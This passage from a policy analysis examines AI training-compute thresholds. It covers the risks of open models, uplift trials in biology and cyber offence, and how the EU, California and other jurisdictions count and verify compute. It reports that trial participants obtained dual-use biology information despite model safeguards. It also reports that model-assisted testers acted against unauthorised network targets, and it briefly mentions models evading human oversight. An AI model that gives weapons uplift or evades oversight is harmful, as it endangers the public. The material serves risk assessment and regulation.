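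Beam is also more cautious than most of its open rivals. Of the 13 models that Reflection tested, ten refused 36% or less of the high-risk biology requests.

### Marginal risk

Reflection defends the release of Beam by appealing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a library book contains the same instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Reflection compares Beam with other open models rather than with the internet alone, and it rates the added risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Beam is unexceptional among those models in many areas. It came eighth of 13 on a broad test of molecular biology, but first, by a narrow margin, on a test about human pathogens.

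This reasoning makes sense for a single release, since withholding Beam would not remove its competitors from the internet. It is weaker as a general rule, because developers who follow it could greatly increase risk through a series of small steps. If each new open model made a successful attack 10% more likely than the last one did, no single release would look important, but ten releases would multiply the likelihood by 2.6.

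Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a more capable open model. Beam users scored 0.4 on average and Kimi users scored 6.6, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

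Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, but the trial can't support that conclusion. The trial had no group that used only the internet. Its groups were also too small to reliably detect rare successes, which matter more than the average score for a weapon that could start a pandemic. If a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

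### Trials against the internet alone

The usual way to measure marginal risk is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Early trials in biology found little difference, but they tested older models and their results are now of historical interest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans (p = 0.64). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that RAND used models from the summer of 2023.

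Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

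Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

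One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offers another, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, many people in the model group had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis implied that 56 people had identified the right fragments and that only 12 of them had assembled them, a success rate of 21%. But only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

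Choosing the fragments was a purely computational step, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they suggest that future trials could find more uplift. This is a forecast, and testing it would require repeating the laboratory work with newer models.

The models of 2025 already helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with results from experts using only the internet, novices with models beat the experts. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in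 getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's, because the ten people who did the written tasks alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order.

Yu and colleagues found a large effect in cyber security as well. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience, and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open language model. Participants ran the model through a coding agent that could carry out commands. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The researchers chose this model partly because its safety refusals rarely interrupted authorised tests.

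| Result | With a model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who found weaknesses in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who acted outside the authorised targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with a model did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score came from someone working without one. When the researchers ran the same model on its own, it scored 76 but never got into the internal network. Human skill and the model's ability evidently complemented each other. The last row of the table is relevant to accidents as well as crime, because people using the model made 505 attempts on targets they had no permission to attack, compared with 8 by the other group. Four people accounted for most of the 505.

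These participants already had relevant experience, so the trial doesn't show what a complete beginner could do. But someone with partial training may be a more realistic threat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about biology, where people with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

The trials give good evidence that models can increase people's ability to do harm, especially when all the work is digital. They give much less evidence about how that increase varies with training compute, because none of them compared otherwise similar models trained with different amounts of compute. The trials found null results in 2023 and large effects in 2025 and 2026, which fits the view that more capable models are more dangerous, but the tasks, participants and tools also changed.

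### Narrow biological models

Some potentially dangerous models need little compute because they do only one kind of work. Heim and Koessler distinguish specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from language models trained on large amounts of biological sequence data, such as ESM3. A sequence is the order of the units that make up DNA, RNA or a protein. A model that predicts how changes to a virus's sequence affect its behaviour could help someone design a gene therapy or a more dangerous pathogen.

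Such specialised tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore miss them, even if they were more useful to a weapons designer than any chatbot. This is the argument for the separate threshold in the 2023 US executive order, which was 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, researchers had estimated that one model met the lower threshold, while no developer had officially reported a model that met the higher one.

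Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold suits biology. Data quality matters much more for specialised tools than for general-purpose models, and there is little research on how the abilities of specialised tools grow with compute. A threshold as low as 10^23 FLOP also no longer exempts small organisations. At the rental price and chip speed used earlier, a run of that size costs about $125,000, which many university laboratories can afford.

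These specialised tools mainly extend what trained biologists can do, because a protein or DNA design is of little use to somebody who can't make and test it. Most uplift trials measure a different danger, which is that a general-purpose model can explain each step to a beginner.

### Which harms compute tracks

Training compute is most informative about harms that require rare expertise, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or the production of a known biological weapon. Weak models can't give much help with these, and general ability rises with compute. Compute is also relevant to the risk of losing control of a model, because evading human oversight takes skill. Even in these areas, it indicates little about a model's safeguards or who has access to it, and it fails as a measure of risk for narrow biological models.

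It is less certain that more capable models pose more risk through influence campaigns. On Anthropic's test of automated campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. A more capable model may run a campaign better, but the campaign's effect still depends on whether it reaches real people and persuades them.

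Training compute is a poor guide to how much harm a model's bias can do. A simple model that screens every job applicant at a large employer can do more harm than a frontier model that nobody uses for hiring. When a model's bias is harmful because the model is widely used, the number of people affected measures the harm more directly than the number of training operations does.

Fraud doesn't require a frontier model either, because a cheap one can write a convincing message. The scale of the harm depends more on how many victims a criminal can reach and how easily the criminal can move the money than on the model's capability. More capable agents could still automate more of the work. Harm to children has even less to do with training compute. Small image generators can produce abusive pictures, and the danger from a companion chatbot depends on its design, its age checks and how a child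 uses it.

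## Which laws use a compute threshold, and what do they count?

Most laws with a compute threshold target harms for which training compute is a reasonable guide. California's SB 53 (2025) covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, the EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, for which compute is a weaker guide.

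The laws also differ in whether a developer can contest how its model is classified. In California, a model above the threshold is a frontier model by definition. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold is risky, but the developer can rebut that presumption with good evidence.

| Instrument | Threshold | Legal effect | Main duties | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
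| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; 10^20 FLOP/s for computing clusters | Fixed, but provisional | Report training runs, security measures and test results to the government | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
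| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Fixed definition | Publish basic facts about the model and report incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Fixed definition | Publish a safety framework, assess risks, report incidents | State legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |
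| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (2026) | Presumably 10^26 FLOP | Fixed definition | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | State legislature | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | One of several conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents | Government, by decree | In force since January 2026 |

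### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered law through Executive Order 14110 (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October. Developers had to tell the federal government about any training run above that size, along with how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), companies also had to report computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have that capacity, and at 40% of their peak speed they would complete 10^26 operations in about a month.

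The order told the Commerce Department to define its own technical criteria and update them regularly. The original numbers were to apply only until the department defined those criteria.

The EU was negotiating its AI Act at about the same time and reached political agreement in December 2023. European negotiators used the American threshold as a benchmark, according to CSIS, but the EU set its own ten times lower. CSIS also reports that most US state bills still refer to the American threshold.

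GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, was at about twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of the American one. In December 2023 the European Commission expected its threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's new Gemini model. No model was known to have crossed the American threshold of 10^26, so the executive order in effect gave the government advance notice of the next generation of models.

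The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. This supports a threshold near the frontier of the time, but it would have supported 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24 about equally well.

The EU explained more fully how it derived a less important threshold. Any developer of a general-purpose model must document it and adopt a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines, training compute of 10^23 operations is a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can also generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission started from a statement in the Act that a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. It then estimated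 the training compute of eight models of roughly that size at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the 6ND formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens.

By May 2026 both of the higher thresholds applied to existing models. Epoch AI's estimates, which CSIS cites, put three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These estimates come from outside the companies and leave out models about which too little is known.

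### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations creates a presumption that a model has them. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, users and developers may discover what a model can do only after its release, and compute was one of the relevant approximations available when the Act became law.

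A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must give the total to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep track of the model's compute in case later training takes it over.

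The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark scores or a forecast from scaling laws. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model harmless, because it regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the case.

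This procedure gives the EU some flexibility even if the threshold never changes. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability. A model just above 10^25 that would have been at the frontier in 2023 may be far behind it in 2026, and its developer would then have a reasonable case for an exemption. But the developer has to prepare a case for every such model, and the Commission has to judge each one.

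For designating models below the threshold, Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach among businesses, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
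- the number of registered end-users

A small model with very many users could therefore come under the strictest rules. After six months, a developer with new reasons could ask the Commission to reconsider.

A model with systemic risk also loses the exemptions that the Act gives to open-source models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold, so Meta has the same duties as a company that keeps its weights secret. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before August 2025.

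The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. By mid-2025, France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold soon. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and left the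 number at 10^25.

Since enforcement began on 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a threshold covers tens of models, those staff could have little time for each one.

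### California's definition and its successors

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law covers a developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past that total. Every covered developer must publish basic facts about a model at release, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

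Heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. These developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

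The revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no customers could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, about $125 million at the rental price used earlier, and still have only the lighter duties.

California has no equivalent of the EU's presumption or its power of designation. The threshold of 10^26 operations determines whether a model is a frontier model, regardless of how capable or dangerous it is. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. These recommendations change nothing unless the legislature acts on them. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and the department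 accepted public comments until June 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. According to CSIS, an earlier version had cost tests instead of the revenue test. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in compute, as well as distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS suggests that the rule for distilled models was a response to DeepSeek's cheap but capable R1.

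Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is modelled substantially on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so its threshold is presumably also 10^26. The main addition is that developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Whistleblower protections and a duty to make disclosures to the state start in January 2027, and the framework and audit rules start a year later.

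Lawyers disagree about how burdensome this arrangement is. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. The second description fits the threshold better, because a developer can add up its training compute once and compare it with a single number. Its duties above that number still differ from state to state.

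### South Korea and the federal proposal

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. The duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of serious and widespread harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

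This is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, because a high compute total leads to a closer look before any duties apply. But a system has to meet all the conditions, so a dangerous one that used less compute isn't covered. The EU's approach is more flexible on this point.

The US federal government has had no compute threshold for AI models since Biden's order was revoked. In June 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their models before release. The administration has also tried to limit state regulation. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

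A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the override would last for three years after enactment, but nobody has formally introduced the draft. If Congress passed it in that form, it would probably suspend most of the duties that depend on the state thresholds. The states might argue that some of their rules, such as incident reporting for models already on sale, regulate the use of a model rather than its development.

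A federal threshold could also change California's threshold without overriding it. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law that serves the purposes of the state's law.

### What counts towards the total

Two laws can use the same unit and still produce different totals for the same model, because developers also use compute to improve models in ways other than pre-training and fine-tuning. A developer might use an existing model to write training examples, discard most of them and train on the rest, or might train a separate model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. A law can include this compute, exclude it or leave the question open.

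The EU counts "cumulative" compute, which Recital 111 of the AI Act explains with the examples of pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers reinforcement learning, including the many trial answers that a model generates during it. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

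SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating this data is preparation for training, while the state could argue that it is part of the training run.

| Activity | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
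| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded examples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model that a distilled model imitates | Not counted | Not mentioned |
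| Safety tests and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |

In a hypothetical case, a developer pre-trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations by the 6ND formula. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning add 1.5 × 10^25. Before pre-training, the developer also used an older model with 500 billion parameters to generate 20 trillion tokens of private synthetic text, and kept the best tenth. At 2N operations per token, generating all 20 trillion tokens took 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 operations.

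| | EU guidelines | SB 53, if it excludes synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Total | 1.07 × 10^26 | 8.7 × 10^25 |

The model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 under either rule, but it is a frontier model in California only if the state counts synthetic data. If the EU excluded the text that the developer discarded, the total would be 8.9 × 10^25. The Commission includes that text because the developer had to generate all the text to find the best part.

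The exclusion of distillation could matter even more. A developer might spend 5 × 10^26 operations training a very large model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one. Under the EU's rules, the smaller model's total would include the compute used to generate training text with the larger model, but none of the 5 × 10^26 operations. If the smaller model reuses some of the larger one's parameters, however, the guidelines require the developer to count the compute that trained them. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model, so Minitron's total would probably have to include the compute used to train that model.

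The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips can perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so two training runs with the same total can differ in cost. SB 53 also counts integer operations, so developers can't avoid the threshold by switching to integers.

### When someone changes a finished model

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and few of them could carry out the risk assessments that the EU expects of a frontier developer. The European Commission therefore treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version, with the legal duties that follow, only if the modification changes the model significantly. As a guide, it considers a modification significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a model with systemic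 risk, the Commission presumes that the significantly modified version is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

A third of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that doesn't know the original total and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Erben and colleagues estimate that the post-training of DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of the total compute, so even that would have fallen short of a third if an outside company had done it.

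The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just below 10^25 operations. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Neither company clearly has to notify the Commission, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second added only 22% to the original compute. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission, because the EU treats all of a developer's later work as part of the same model. The Commission could still decide that the second company had changed the model enough to become its provider, since the one-third rule is only indicative.

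SB 53 is less clear about outside modifiers. The more natural reading is that a small company can fine-tune a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The doubt comes from the law's definition of a frontier model, which adds later training to the original run. That might mean anyone who fine-tunes a model above 10^26 has produced another frontier model.

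In California, a developer's further training of its own model adds to that model's total, even after release. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer later uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. But if a developer makes two separate versions of a base model that used 7 × 10^25 operations, and uses another 2 × 10^25 on each, each version totals 9 × 10^25 and stays below the threshold. Building the second version on top of the first would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

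Once a model is above the threshold, its developer must publish a new report whenever it releases a substantially modified version. SB 53 does not define "substantially", so each large developer can set its own standard, but it must explain that standard publicly in its safety framework.

### Who can check the figure

Governments currently have to rely mostly on what developers tell them. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the US all lack an independent technical method for verifying reported compute or detecting undisclosed training runs.

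The EU asks developers how much training compute they used and how they estimated it. It allows an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP may have used anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. A developer whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold of 10^25, may have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them for breaking the rules, so it could ask for the records behind an estimate.

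California's SB 53 requires developers to report a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its total training compute. A developer that believes it is below the threshold has no reason to file a report. The law partly addresses this problem by directing the Department of Technology to favour definitions that outsiders can verify. It also protects whistleblowers, who might expose a false figure.

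Outsiders can estimate training compute, but only roughly if the developer publishes little. Suppose an analyst believes a company used between 50,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for two to four months, at between 20% and 60% of their peak speed. The lowest values give about 5 × 10^25 operations and the highest about 6 × 10^26, a twelvefold range that includes California's threshold. Errors this large are realistic, since the published estimate for GPT-4.5 may be ten times too high. Even for well-documented models, the two standard methods give estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 on average.

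Cloud companies' usage records could provide a better check, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. At the speed Meta achieved with its H100 chips, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A cloud company could warn a regulator when a customer had used, say, half of that. But this check would miss developers that own their chips, and it would fail if a customer divided its work among several cloud companies.

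Chip-hours also don't show what the chips were doing. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites an accuracy of 95% across ten model designs. But if only one job in a hundred was AI training and the classifier was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, about 84% of the jobs it flagged would be false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work. Monitoring a data centre's electricity use can also produce false alarms, because weather models and other scientific computing can draw as much power as AI training.

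The most direct solution would be a chip that counts its own operations and reports them in a form its owner can't alter. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they were designed for debugging, and software that the chip's owner controls can access them. Tamper-resistant versions exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. A regulator that chose this method today would wait five and a half to eight years for it to become widespread.

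## Why does a fixed threshold weaken as AI improves?

Even if a regulator could verify every developer's training compute exactly, the same total would correspond to a different level of capability each year. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, and some of their methods add nothing to the count. Models just below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time, which is a reason to lower it. Developers also spend more on training every year, and chips get cheaper, so more models end up above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

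### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per operation. It improves when developers find better architectures, training procedures or data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that Anson Ho wrote in February 2026, explains the usual way to express it, which is effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

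The efficiency gain is measured against the methods of a reference year. If developers in 2026 need a third of the operations they needed in 2025 for the same result, a 2026 training run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 terms.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g every year, it falls tenfold in 1/log10(g) years, or about 2.1 years for g = 3. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. At a threefold annual improvement, a developer could reach the ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 with 10^25 by the end of 2025, and with 10^24 in early 2028.

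The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024. It covers pre-training alone, and most later estimates are higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated threefold in 2025, while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold that year. The main method in Ho and colleagues' benchmark study gave sixfold, and two alternative methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

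The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher. For each level of capability, Scher looked for the model that reached it with the least compute, then measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was 16× per year, while an average using Scher's own subjective weights was 60×. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2× and 50×.

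| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Ho and others, 2025 (main method) | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Scher, 2025 (median) | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, 2025 (weighted average) | 60-fold | 7 months |

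None of these numbers is reliable. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy before they can reveal a long trend. Some calculations rest on so few models that they give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

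Ho also accepts that one of the earlier studies has a serious problem, because it assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because of a simple comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, which implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

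### Who benefits from better methods

Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. Ho discusses an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

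Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its training text. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

If this account is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old inventions that help more as developers build bigger models. Small developers would benefit much less, and compute would continue to separate them from the leaders. Ho thinks better data also explains much of the progress, because developers now filter their text heavily and generate a lot of it with other models. Better data can help small models as well as large ones. This explanation also fits the recent past better, since models improved in the year before Ho's essay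 without much growth in training compute. According to IT之家, Anthropic also credits many recent gains to better algorithms.

In the long run, fast enough progress would make any compute threshold useless. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. A single H100 running for a year at the speed Meta achieved performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take no more than that in about eight years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in about four if it improved tenfold. But neither rate is likely to hold that steadily, and improvements that work only at large scale wouldn't help someone with one chip.

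The price of using a finished model is also falling, but that is a separate trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Neither changes the number of operations needed to train a model, so a regulator who lowered a threshold in line with prices would lower it too fast. After removing both effects, the paper estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price about threefold a year.

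### Post-training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason has since changed both pre-training's share of compute and the results of training.

OpenAI's o1 is the article's main example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its highest reasoning setting. On the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

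Comparing o1 with GPT-4o overstates the effect of training alone, because o1 also uses more compute on each answer, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. DeepSeek provides firmer evidence. Reinforcement learning raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute that DeepSeek had used to pre-train the base model.

Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast. If a developer uses a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training, one tenfold increase makes the two amounts equal. After that, compute for reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the developer's supply of chips.

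A developer can also prioritize a new method over increasing training compute. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

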